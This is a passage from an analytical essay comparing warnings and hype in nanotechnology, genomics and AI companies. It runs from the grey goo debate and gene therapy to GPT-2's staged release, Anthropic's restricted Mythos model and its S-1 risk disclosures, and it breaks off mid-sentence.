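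So Smalley had an interest in denying the danger and Drexler in asserting it. A listener who discounted every interested speaker would have had to ignore them both and judge the danger from the chemistry alone. Smalley's position is less familiar today. He thought nanotechnology's benefits were almost limitless and its worst danger imaginary, whereas the heads of frontier labs tend to assert both great benefits and great dangers.

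Smalley's side won the dispute over funding. Two days after the letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorizing about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already used in which molecules arrange themselves.

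### Drexler gives up the goo

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that molecular manufacturing did not require self-replicating machines. A factory the size of a desktop appliance could make the parts for another factory while bolted in place and unable to feed on its surroundings. Runaway replicators remained physically possible, but they would be hard to build and of little use. Drexler and Phoenix thought governments should prohibit them anyway, but worried more about new weapons and an arms race.

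Drexler complained the same month, in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and distracted people from strategic competition. This may have been partly a retreat from his own warning, which had become an embarrassment and made his research programme easier to dismiss. But he did not invent fixed factories to escape the controversy, since he had described them in a technical book in 1992, long before Joy's essay.

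The new design also allowed production to grow exponentially without requiring any individual machine to survive in the wild. Drexler therefore kept the technology's promise while removing the original danger, which Smalley had tried to remove by denying that the technology could exist. By then, however, many people had heard of grey goo and very few had heard of nanofactories.

### The danger in the particles

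Manufacturers were already selling sunscreens, coatings and tyres that used another kind of nanotechnology. These products contained tiny particles of familiar materials such as carbon and titanium dioxide, which can conduct electricity, turn transparent or become more reactive when ground or grown to that size. People could ask whether these particles were safe without forecasting anything.

In 2004 Swiss Re's *Nanotechnology* told other insurers that some nanoparticles could pass from the lungs into the blood, and perhaps into the brain, and that almost nobody had studied the long-term effects. Its main comparison was with asbestos, whose fibres harm the lungs because of their size and shape, not because they are poisonous in the ordinary sense. Some carbon nanotubes, which are hollow threads of carbon, have a similar size and shape. A British factory inspector warned of the harm from asbestos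 dust in 1898, and American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918, but the European Union did not ban every form of asbestos until 1999. Swiss Re conceded that nanotubes were only a small part of nanomaterials and thought most of the particles were probably not toxic in the strict sense, but it feared that a product could seem harmless for years while it spread everywhere.

Swiss Re advised insurers to limit their worst-case losses, define exactly when a loss counted as having occurred, and refuse to cover claims based only on fear of future illness. CORDIS's *Insurance industry warned of nanotechnology risks* reported that insurers might need to reconsider covering nanotechnology products at all until they knew more. Lloyd's, the insurance market, later gave similar advice and noted that copper and silver nanoparticles had harmed aquatic life. Insurers can benefit from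 fear because it can justify higher premiums. But they lose good business if they exaggerate a danger and pay claims if they ignore a real one, so they have more reason than manufacturers or campaigners to estimate the risk accurately.

Swiss Re was surprised that the political debate focused on self-assembling robots while the hazards of real materials received little attention. Governments spent more than $3 billion on nanotechnology research in 2003, but toxicologists struggled to get funding for safety studies because sponsors wanted scientific progress or valuable patents.

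The British government had meanwhile commissioned its own inquiry. In June 2003 Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the field's opportunities and uncertainties. HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005) says the aim was a regulatory system that would address public concerns and still let the technology develop. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) suspected that Sainsbury had expected the scientists to declare nanotechnology safe. If so, the working group was poorly chosen for that purpose. Ann Dowling, a mechanical engineer at Cambridge, chaired it, and its members included nanotechnologists but also the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt and Anthony Seaton, a specialist in occupational lung disease.

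Their report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), found many benefits and called for immediate research into the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, which it described as one small area of the field. The group put grey goo in an appendix, having found no evidence that serious scientists were trying to build such machines. Its recommendations were specific:

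- Regulators should treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new chemical, even if the ordinary form was already on the market.
- Factories and laboratories should handle manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous.
- Nobody should release free nanoparticles into the environment, for example to clean polluted soil, until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.
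- An independent scientific committee should approve nanoparticles before companies put them in products such as cosmetics, and labels should list them.
- The government should fund a research centre on their safety, at £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years.

A member of the group, writing in Physics World, called the report a welcome dose of common sense at a time when scare stories and announcements of breakthroughs were appearing almost every week. The recommendations have aged well because they would have made sense whether or not the particles proved dangerous.

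### Testing the comparison with asbestos

Seaton later helped test the warning. In 2008 he, Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. They chose the abdomen because its lining resembles that of the chest, where asbestos causes mesothelioma, an aggressive cancer. If shape was the problem, only long fibres should do damage, because the immune cells that clear away debris can swallow short fibres but not long ones.

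Each mouse received an injection of 50 micrograms. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* reports that after a week, the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and small lumps of immune cells, called granulomas, on the underside of the diaphragm, but the short ones had not. *Macrophage Recognition of Crystals and Nanoparticles* notes that asbestos produced the same kind of inflammation. The result was striking, but a week is too short for cancer to develop, and workers inhale particles rather than having them injected.

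Other experiments filled some of the gaps. Takagi and colleagues had already found mesothelioma in mice injected with nanotubes, but critics objected that the dose was 60 times Poland's and that the mice were genetically prone to cancer. Muller and colleagues gave rats very short nanotubes, at higher doses even allowing for a rat's size, and saw no mesothelioma after two years. This was less reassuring than it looked, because Poland's result predicted it. Later, *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes* tested three doses on groups of 20 cancer-prone mice. At 300 micrograms, 19 mice developed mesothelioma, and even at 3 micrograms it killed four.

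*Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma* cites work in which long nanotubes injected around the lungs also caused mesothelioma in 10% to 25% of ordinary mice, compared with 9% for asbestos. Results for inhalation, the route that matters most for workers, were more mixed. According to *Assessment of Pristine Carbon Nanotubes Toxicity in Rodent Models*, rats that inhaled one thick, straight type of nanotube developed lung tumours but no mesothelioma in the lining of the chest. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified that type as possibly carcinogenic to humans in 2014, and said the evidence on other nanotubes was too thin to classify them. *Assessment of the Carcinogenicity of Carbon Nanotubes in the Respiratory System* (Barbarino and Giordano, 2021) still describes the danger as a subject of intense research.

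The warning that nanotechnology may be the next asbestos was partly right, and scientists narrowed it to a claim about long, stiff, durable fibres. They could not have narrowed the grey goo warning this way, because no assembler existed to test.

### Nordmann's objection and its critics

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that ethicists were making the imbalance worse. His *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007) describes a common form of argument: if nanotechnology lets us live for centuries or link our brains to machines, then we will face grave questions about fairness and identity. Readers begin to worry about these questions as though the technology were on its way, although nobody has argued that it is. Nordmann added that people have a limited supply of ethical concern, and that any they devote to incredible futures is not available for present problems. Audétat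 reports a related complaint, that studying the ethics of an implausible technology lends it credibility. Nordmann's argument is close to the objection to criti-hype that Vinsel made years later, but Nordmann directed his at a way of reasoning.

Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that whether a question is speculative is beside the point. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever lets them protect or create the most value, which will sometimes be an unlikely event with enormous consequences. A rule against speculative questions, in her view, would also leave scientists without guidance until a technology existed, when it might be too late to change course. Armin Grunwald, who advised the German parliament on technology, defended speculation in 2010 on different grounds. He argued that thinking about far-off possibilities can clarify what people mean by health or human nature, as long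 as nobody mistakes it for a forecast or for advice to regulators.

Roache is right that a low probability is not enough to dismiss a danger. But her reply works only if we have at least a rough idea of how low the probability is, and Nordmann argues that the "if" sentence lets writers skip estimating it. His claim that concern is limited is weaker. Philosophers who stopped writing about immortality would not have taken up experiments on mice instead. But the competition he described could do real harm when it is for governments' money and attention.

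### What scientists and the public feared

If grey goo had dominated people's thinking, the public should have been more frightened of nanotechnology than scientists were. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), by Dietram Scheufele and colleagues, compared a telephone survey of 1,015 American adults with a survey of 363 leading nanotechnology researchers. The researchers were more optimistic about the benefits and less worried about most risks, such as loss of privacy. But more than 30% of them worried about effects on human health, compared with about 20% of the public, and 20% worried about new kinds of pollution, compared with 15% of the public.

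That is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which experts try to calm a nervous public, and Smalley's anxious school students were evidently not typical. It suggests that the warnings about toxicity had reached scientists but not most of the public. MacKenzie's certainty trough may also help explain it, since people close to the work knew how little anybody had tested.

In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues tested how learning about nanotechnology affected people's opinions of it. Their experiment involved more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about the subject. Some read a short, balanced account of possible benefits and risks, and others received no information. Among those who received no information, opinions did not depend on cultural outlook. Among those who read the account, people who favoured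 free markets and traditional authority became more confident of the benefits, while people with egalitarian and communal values became more worried about the risks. Many researchers had expected familiarity to increase support, but the experiment gave no evidence that it does. The results also suggest that even a carefully worded warning may not mean the same thing to everyone.

### Where the rules and the money went

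The warnings about particles slowly led to rules. The European Union has required cosmetics companies to mark nanomaterials on their labels since 2013, and manufacturers to supply specific safety data on chemicals in nanoparticle form since 2020. In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended in 2013 that workers' exposure to carbon nanotubes not exceed one microgram per cubic metre of air. Governments passed no comparable rules about self-replicating machines. Drexler's warning led to some voluntary guidelines from the Foresight Institute and inspired many works of fiction.

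Funding for safety research came more slowly. The British government declined to set up the centre that the Royal Society's group had asked for. In 2007 its scientific advisers found that it had been spending only about £600,000 a year on research into the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. American spending on environmental, health and safety research rose from about $35 million in 2005 to roughly $90 million in 2010, or from about 3% to 5% of the federal nanotechnology budget.

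Swiss Re and Drexler both thought that grey goo had drawn attention away from more serious matters, and the small early budgets for toxicology fit that view. But Swiss Re also gave a simpler explanation for the budgets, which is that sponsors wanted patents and discoveries. They would probably have neglected toxicology even if nobody had imagined grey goo. There is also little sign that people disbelieved the toxicologists because they had grown tired of grey goo, since most of the public had heard too little about either.

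The grey goo scare may even have helped, by adding to the pressure for an inquiry. Sainsbury commissioned one seven months after Crichton's novel came out and a few weeks after newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology. Campaigners were already raising the toxicity of particles, so the order of events can't show how much the scare mattered. But the scientists he appointed were free to set the robots aside and study the particles. The large promises had a similarly mixed effect. They drew billions towards applications, and some of that money eventually paid for safety research that a more modest field might never have afforded.

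Toxicologists also had an advantage over Drexler because nobody could plausibly accuse them of advertising and they did not need the public to believe in assemblers. Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible did not weaken the case for testing nanotubes.

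## Genomics: large promises and company risk disclosures

Promises and warnings were much more closely connected in genomics, the study of an organism's complete DNA, than in nanotechnology, where the toxicologists who tested nanotubes had little to do with the people promising assemblers. The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, paid scholars to study the harm its results might cause. Companies that hoped to profit from those results had to disclose their risks to investors in writing.

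### What scientists promised, and by when

Caulfield's *Spinning the Genome* (2018) recalls that American researchers won federal money for the Human Genome Project in the 1980s by promising politicians that revolutionary technologies and cures would come soon. Francis Collins, who took over the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1993, later said that it "dwarfs going to the moon". When scientists announced a first draft of the genome in June 2000, President Clinton predicted that it would transform the treatment of most, if not all, human diseases.

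Most of these promises had no date, but Collins gave one in a lecture that the New England Journal of Medicine published in 1999. He imagined a doctor's appointment in 2010. A 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol takes genetic tests and learns that he has a raised risk of heart disease, colon cancer and lung cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs to suit his genes, and he gives up smoking because of his lung cancer risk.

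In 2010 the journal Nature asked whether the genomic revolution had arrived. According to *Falling giants and the rise of gene editing*, Collins and Craig Venter, who had led a rival commercial effort to sequence the genome, both answered, in effect, "Not yet". A year later, *Deflating the genomic bubble* (Evans, Meslin and colleagues, 2011) explained why. Most of the genetic variants that affect common diseases change a person's risk only slightly, and even tests that combined dozens of them gave doctors little useful information. For example, about one American in 1,000 develops Crohn's disease, and a test might move a patient's risk to one in 500 or one in 2,000, which would not help the doctor much.

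Collins's smoker would probably have kept smoking. Evans and colleagues found little evidence that people permanently change their diet or exercise when they learn of a genetic risk. If such news did have a strong effect, it could also do harm, because as many people would learn that their risk was below average as above it, and those with below-average risk might take less care.

Some benefits had arrived. Researchers could test a genome at millions of points and would soon know the genes behind most single-gene disorders, so families who had waited years for a diagnosis could hope to get one. Genetic tests could guide treatment with a few drugs. Evans and colleagues expected great benefits over several decades, but thought governments should reconsider how much they spent on genomics and how little on getting people to smoke and drink less. One of them, Theresa Marteau, was a health psychologist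 whose field stood to gain from this advice.

By 2017 companies were selling many drugs developed partly through genomics, especially for cancer and autoimmune diseases. *Personalised Medicine and the Economy of Biotechnological Promise* (Sturdy, 2017) points out that these drugs often suit only small groups of patients, so companies charge high prices for them. Health services had expected personalized medicine to save them money. They could have saved some by testing which patients would benefit from older drugs, but doctors wanted better evidence that this worked and manufacturers did not want fewer customers. Sturdy concludes that personalized medicine kept its promises to investors much better than those to health services.

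Sturdy also argues that nobody can reliably distinguish hype from a sound promise until afterwards, which seems too pessimistic. In 2000, Marteau and Neil Holtzman argued in the same journal as Collins that genes would predict most common diseases poorly. Collins was right about the general direction, and doctors now treat sickle-cell disease by editing patients' genes. But people at the time had good reasons to doubt his timetable.

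### Where the exaggeration began

Caulfield, a Canadian professor of health law, thinks much of the hype about science begins before it reaches the media, though the people he asks almost always blame the media. In anonymous interviews, senior academics admitted that the forecasts of social impact in their grant applications were "charades". A study of 462 press releases about health research found exaggerated advice in 40% of them, and newspapers often repeated the exaggeration. In a study of newspaper coverage of stem cells, almost 70% of articles contained predictions of treatments within five to ten years or sooner, and these optimistic predictions came mostly from scientists.

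Few of these people knowingly lied. British press officers told interviewers that their releases about brain scans were balanced, although other researchers had found the coverage exaggerated. In 2012, James Evans told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that a "dramatic alignment of interests" could inflate a bubble without anyone meaning harm.

Newspapers exaggerated genetics research less than their reputation suggests. Caulfield and Tania Bubela compared 627 newspaper articles with the scientific papers behind them. Progress Educational Trust's *No evidence of media genohype* reports that only 11% of the articles made moderately or highly exaggerated claims, and 63% did not exaggerate at all. But 85% mentioned only benefits, so the coverage as a whole could mislead readers even when each statement was accurate.

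In 1997, during the European dispute over genetically modified crops, the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller wrote a report advising the industry association EuropaBio that biotechnology companies should stay out of public arguments about health and environmental risks. *Shifting tenses* (Brown, 2006) quotes from a copy leaked to Greenpeace. The consultants called these arguments "communications killing fields" and recommended symbols that would inspire hope. Monsanto soon adopted the slogan "Food, Health and Hope". The consultants evidently did not believe that talk of danger would help sell modified crops.

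### Paying people to look for harm

In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the NIH's first director of the genome project, told a press conference that part of the project's budget would pay for research on its effects on society. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij's *Adapt or perish?* (2014) calls the announcement sudden and unexpected. The research became known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications". Its share of the NIH's genome budget rose from 3% at the start to 5% by 1991, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum. By the end of the 1999 financial year, the NIH's genome institute had spent more than $58 million on ELSI, and the Department of Energy, its partner in the project, had spent another $18.2 million.

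Watson had serious reasons for concern, since eugenicists had used ideas about heredity to justify forced sterilization in America and mass murder in Nazi Germany. He also had tactical reasons, and *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying that the programme "kept us from being attacked". Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the programme's working group, reported hearing him say he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Watson enjoyed provoking people and Andrews had fallen out with the project, so the second remark is weaker evidence. But *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, by Boyer and McEwen, also describes the programme as a political afterthought that only gradually became integral to the science.

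*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes a 1989 hearing at which Senator Al Gore told an energy official that setting aside funds for such research would show whether people should take the department seriously. Gore saw the funding as a sign of responsibility, but some genome scientists feared it would lead the public to think the project needed watching. Bioethicists worried that it would make their field beholden to the project and turn their attention from genome research to its future applications.

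That shift of attention could make the science look more powerful. Scholars who debate who should be allowed to see a person's genetic forecast have usually assumed that the forecast will be useful. This resembles Nordmann's complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, argues more generally that hopes and fears about biotechnology inflate each other. The history of genetic testing supports him, because both the promised cures and many of the feared harms depended on genes predicting a great deal. When genes turned out to predict much less, both looked exaggerated. For example, doctors had expected bad news from home genetic tests to cause great anxiety, but CMAJ describes a study in which more than 90% of those who completed the follow-up reported no distress from the test.

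Some critics call such overstated warnings "ethics hype" and suspect they can mislead the public and produce bad policy. Nobody seems to have measured whether the programme made genomics look more powerful, more responsible or both.

The programme's independence was a more immediate problem. In early 1996, Collins vetoed the working group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned in February, accusing his centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Her temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, thought the split between science and social research was absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?" Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy". He and an Energy Department official then ordered an outside review, after which the remaining members resigned.

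Dolan and colleagues leave readers to decide whether Collins wanted to curb the group. They conclude that agencies outside the NIH should make national science policy, even though the programme funds their field and gives money to the centre where one of them works.

### The law against genetic discrimination

These scholars helped to spread a warning that insurers and employers would reject people with unfavourable genes. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act with one vote against it in the House and none in the Senate. The law bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse people or charge them more, and employers from using it to decide whom to hire, fire or promote. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Dolan and colleagues credit research from the ethics programme with contributing to this law and with influencing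 a 1996 health insurance law, under which a genetic prediction no longer counted as an existing illness.

Genetic discrimination did happen. The Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway secretly ran genetic tests on workers who had reported wrist injuries, and agreed in 2002 to pay $2.2 million. But researchers who looked for a wider pattern found little evidence of one, except among people at risk of Huntington's disease. Insurers could often identify those people without a test, because the disease runs so clearly in families. The law may have prevented some discrimination after 2008, but it cannot explain why researchers had found so few cases before then.

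The law was still reasonable. Fear of discrimination could stop people from taking useful tests or joining studies, and a ban could reassure them even if few employers would have misused the results. Collins supported the law for years. He had an interest in it because genome research needed volunteers, but that did not make the protection less useful to patients. It was also easy for a genome scientist to warn about discrimination, because the law restricted employers and insurers but not his research.

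### The dangers companies had to list

American securities rules require public companies to describe the main risks of buying their shares. *Management disclosure of risk factors and COVID-19* explains that the risk factors section of the annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission should cover operational, legal, health and environmental risks. Listed AI companies have to write this section too.

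Tutton (2011), in *Promising pessimism*, studied the risk factors in the filings of three genetics companies. deCODE Genetics searched for disease genes in the population of Iceland, DNAPrint Genomics sold DNA tests for ancestry, and NitroMed sold BiDil, a heart drug that American regulators approved in 2005 specifically for black patients. Sociologists had mostly studied the optimistic forecasts that such companies made to investors. Tutton found that the companies also described possible failures, disappointments and financial losses.

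Company risk disclosures could be blunt. In the *Risk Factors* section of a 2003 share filing, a gene-sequencing company disclosed that it had lost about $34 million the year before and almost $126 million in total, and that it expected to keep losing money "for the foreseeable future".

A list of risk factors can support a company's case to investors in several ways. A 1995 law generally protects companies from lawsuits over incorrect forecasts if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings, so a company that describes the dangers in detail can promise more with less legal risk. Investors can also learn from the list what has to go right. The warning "We may not win approval for our drug" is also a reminder that the company has a drug and that approval would be valuable. And because every listed company publishes risk factors, investors have little reason to be alarmed by them and might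 be more alarmed if a company left them out.

For the same reason, investors can learn little about a company's honesty from the mere presence of a list of risks. The maturity of a biotechnology company's technology was a better clue to its prospects. *Translational Science by Public Biotechnology Companies in the IPO "Class of 2000"* found that companies that went public in 2000 with the least developed technologies did significantly worse over the next decade than those with more mature ones.

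These disclosures differ from warnings about superintelligence because they mostly concern harm to shareholders if the technology or the business fails. They were accurate for all three of Tutton's companies. By the end of 2009, DNAPrint had closed, an investment firm had bought NitroMed, and deCODE had filed for bankruptcy. Many Icelanders had earlier bought deCODE shares on an unregulated market, with their government's encouragement. According to Brown, the shares had fallen to less than a tenth of their original value by about 2003. Tutton's analysis of the language in the filings cannot show how much the warnings affected what investors paid.

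### Gene therapy and Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy tries to treat disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells. In 1995 the NIH was spending about $200 million a year on it, and NIH director Harold Varmus asked a panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky to review the research. Regulators had approved more than 100 trials, but the panel concluded that none had definitively shown that the treatment worked. It blamed researchers and their sponsors for overselling their results and warned that this threatened confidence in the field. The panel wanted more basic research into why the methods were failing.

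Four years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. The trial tested safety and was not meant to cure him. Doctors injected him with a modified cold virus carrying the gene he lacked, and he died four days later, on 17 September 1999.

Investigators then learned that the researchers had not told him about serious side effects in earlier patients, or about monkeys that had died after receiving a similar treatment. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded Genovo, a company that helped fund the institute and had rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university both owned shares in Genovo. The consent form mentioned that they had a financial interest in the trial's success, but not how large it was. Another company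 bought Genovo in 2000, and Wilson's share was reportedly worth $13.5 million.

None of this proves that Wilson took risks for money, and he may simply have believed in the treatment. But his financial interest made every later assurance harder to believe. Gelsinger's father, Paul, defended the doctors at first, then turned against them and sued after learning what they had left out. His change of mind is well documented, but his son's death and the missing information contributed to it as well as the money.

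Federal regulators halted the institute's trials. The NIH also discovered that researchers elsewhere had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events in trials using the same kind of virus. Many investors left the field, but biotechnology shares were collapsing in 2000 anyway, so it is hard to say how many left because of Gelsinger's death. Then two children in a French trial developed leukaemia. Brown notes that the British government nevertheless promised £10 million in 2003 to revive gene therapy research. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, and American regulators approved one for an inherited disease in 2017.

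The 1995 panel warned that researchers were making exaggerated claims, but it did not predict a death. In 1999, some of those researchers were still not telling patients enough.

### Standards as a defence against regulation

Companies that sell genetic tests directly to the public have to be careful how much they promise. Customers pay to learn about their future health, but the more a company says a test can reveal, the more the test looks like a medical product that needs regulating. In *Walking the tightrope*, Groves and Tutton (2013) followed four American companies using old versions of their websites and interviews with their representatives. The companies worked together on common standards, partly to persuade regulators that the industry did not need strict industry-specific rules. This work stalled, but Groves and Tutton judged that it had still influenced the regulators' agenda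 and held off new regulation.

The relief ended soon afterward, in November 2013, when the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe, one of the best-known sellers of genetic tests, to stop marketing its health reports until it had approval. The agency needed no new law because it already had power over medical devices.

Stem-cell researchers tried to restrain their own promises. In 2016 the International Society for Stem Cell Research published guidelines that made it part of a scientist's job to promote "accurate, balanced, and responsive public representations" of the work. Under the guidelines, researchers should also check how others describe their results and help their institutions produce material that does not play down risks. Caulfield, who helped write the guidelines, wanted the profession to treat deliberate hype as unethical.

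The rule is sensible, but his own research suggests it will have a limited effect. Most people who exaggerate do not realize it, and the guidelines did not change who gets grants. In 2025, *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* still attributed the hyperbole to fierce competition for unpredictable funding.

### Lost trust, assumed and measured

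Nearly everyone who criticized hype in genomics warned that it would destroy public trust. The 1995 panel gave this warning about gene therapy, and Evans and colleagues wrote that exaggerated expectations would undermine the legitimacy of genomics and threaten its future. Brown expected hype to damage the reputations of entire fields. *The UK's 100,000 Genomes Project* reports that some social scientists think the damage has already happened. None of them compared public trust in genomics before and after its promises failed.

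Caulfield's team measured trust in a survey of more than 1,200 people in Alberta, which he summarized for Big Think. University researchers with government funding were among the groups that respondents trusted most, but trust fell significantly if the researchers took money from industry. The survey provides evidence about how funding affects trust, which experiments have since tested more directly, but not about how failed promises affect it. The studies of discrimination and of anxiety after genetic tests measured whether the predicted harm occurred, but not whether people lost trust in the experts who had predicted it.

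Governments, at least, kept funding genomics. The NIH's genome institute had $391 million for outside research in 2018 and $437 million in 2021, long after the date of Collins's imaginary appointment. Politicians can keep funding a field that the public distrusts, but this support would be surprising if broken promises had ruined the field's reputation.

Patients had more reason to keep track of the promises. Brown quotes a discussion group of people with Parkinson's disease, who followed medical news closely and had seen many breakthroughs come to nothing. One, Rob, said that friends kept telling him about the latest breakthrough, but after he had read about it, "you don't hear of it again". Another, Darren, did not mind scientists announcing results to each other in The Lancet, but he wanted them to wait until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use before telling the general public.

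## What AI companies' warnings have done for their business

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, warned that one of its products might be too capable to release, whereas genetics companies had mostly warned investors that their products might fail. AI companies have given many similar warnings since, and a few of those companies are now among the most valuable in the world. The warnings may have helped their business, as critics often conclude, but the companies also released much better products in the same years, and it is difficult to separate the two effects.

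### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could often write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model out of concern about "malicious applications", such as mass-produced fake news. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and published a version 8% as large. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched in May to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions, and also arranged for selected research institutions to study the full model.

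*How to Share Dangerous AI* summarizes what OpenAI had learned by August. OpenAI's partners had found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. But the company had found no malicious use of the versions it had released, and five other groups had built their own copies of the full model. OpenAI released the full version that November. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said the fears had been misplaced.

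Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that AI research could only keep progressing if researchers considered misuse before they released anything. That argument holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, because the purpose is for researchers to form the habit before they need it.

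OpenAI had nothing to sell when it issued its warning about GPT-2 in February 2019, but it needed money. It set up a for-profit arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. This timing fits the theory that the warning was advertising, but Microsoft also became OpenAI's cloud supplier and its preferred partner for selling the technology, and anyone could judge GPT-2's ability from the published samples. The warning probably brought those samples more readers. If OpenAI hoped to profit from being the only owner of such a model, it lost that position within six months.

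### The statement of May 2023

By 2023 OpenAI was selling products and publishing warnings alongside them. Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* discusses the launch of GPT-4 that March. OpenAI's technical report described a large advance in capability and included a section on how people might misuse the model to make bombs or mix dangerous chemicals.

Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had compiled. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, called the statement a "coming out" for industry leaders, since many people had expressed such concerns only in private. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'" and considered this a form of bluffing. But in summing up his view for Popular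 Science, he wrote that most of them "mean well."

The signatories neither withheld nor offered a product, so the statement could only have benefited them through their reputation or through the rules that some critics suspected they wanted. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, after the statement, but the timing doesn't show that the statement helped bring the investment about. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, first reached a market value of $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day the statement came out. Its shares had jumped the week before because it forecast far higher sales than analysts expected.

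### Claude Mythos and "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but did not put it on general sale, because it thought the model was so good at breaking into computer systems that criminals might do great damage with it. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through a partner programme called Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools.

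Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it. Rob Walker, Fast Company's branding columnist, saw both decisions as examples of AI companies trying to "out-warn each other".

OpenAI's restriction made Altman's remark look foolish, but it also slightly supports Anthropic's decision. After mocking the practice, OpenAI could have offered its tool to everyone Anthropic had turned away. It may have decided that the danger was real, or that restriction was good marketing after all. Outside testers have since examined what Mythos can do, and their tests are a better way to settle whether the danger was real than comparing the two companies' remarks.

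The restriction did not last long. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended Glasswing on 2 June to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without similar safeguards. About a week after the expansion, it released one of its own, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

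Between these two announcements, on 4 June, the company's Anthropic Institute published "When AI Builds Itself", a paper recommending that the world preserve the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of its stock-market filing the same week. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* acknowledges how this looks but rejects the charge of hypocrisy, because Anthropic had already paid a "real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions that spring.

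The paper shows how hard it is to warn about AI without advertising it. Anthropic supported the case for a possible pause with internal figures. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's software, and a typical engineer was producing about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Someone worried about AI that improves itself needs to know those figures, but they would also make good advertising for Claude's coding product.

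Dario Amodei responded to critics of "doom marketing" in a Bloomberg interview that month. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) quotes him as saying that he also discusses remedies, such as changes to taxation, in every interview, but that social media reduces the interviews to three-second clips that look like a marketing stunt. He said his message was that "no doom is coming, but this is something we should see coming".

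This was a fair answer to the complaint he was discussing, which was about his forecasts of job losses. It does not answer the complaint about Mythos or extinction, and "no doom is coming" is an odd phrase from someone who has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 25%. Proposing remedies also doesn't show that a warning isn't marketing, because a company that offers a safer version of a dangerous product has every reason to mention remedies.

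### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. American authorities do not vouch for an S-1's contents, but a company that misleads investors in one can be liable for their losses. A 1995 law protects forecasts that are accompanied by meaningful warnings. It does not cover first sales of shares, but courts apply a similar rule of their own. Anthropic therefore had a strong legal reason to mention every serious danger it knew of.

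After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, but before Anthropic's SEC filing was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried drafting one for the company's lawyers. The wording in the actual filing, quoted at length in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), was more careful. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It considered this most likely if people misused or weaponized such systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy.

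Anthropic was more direct about particular dangers:

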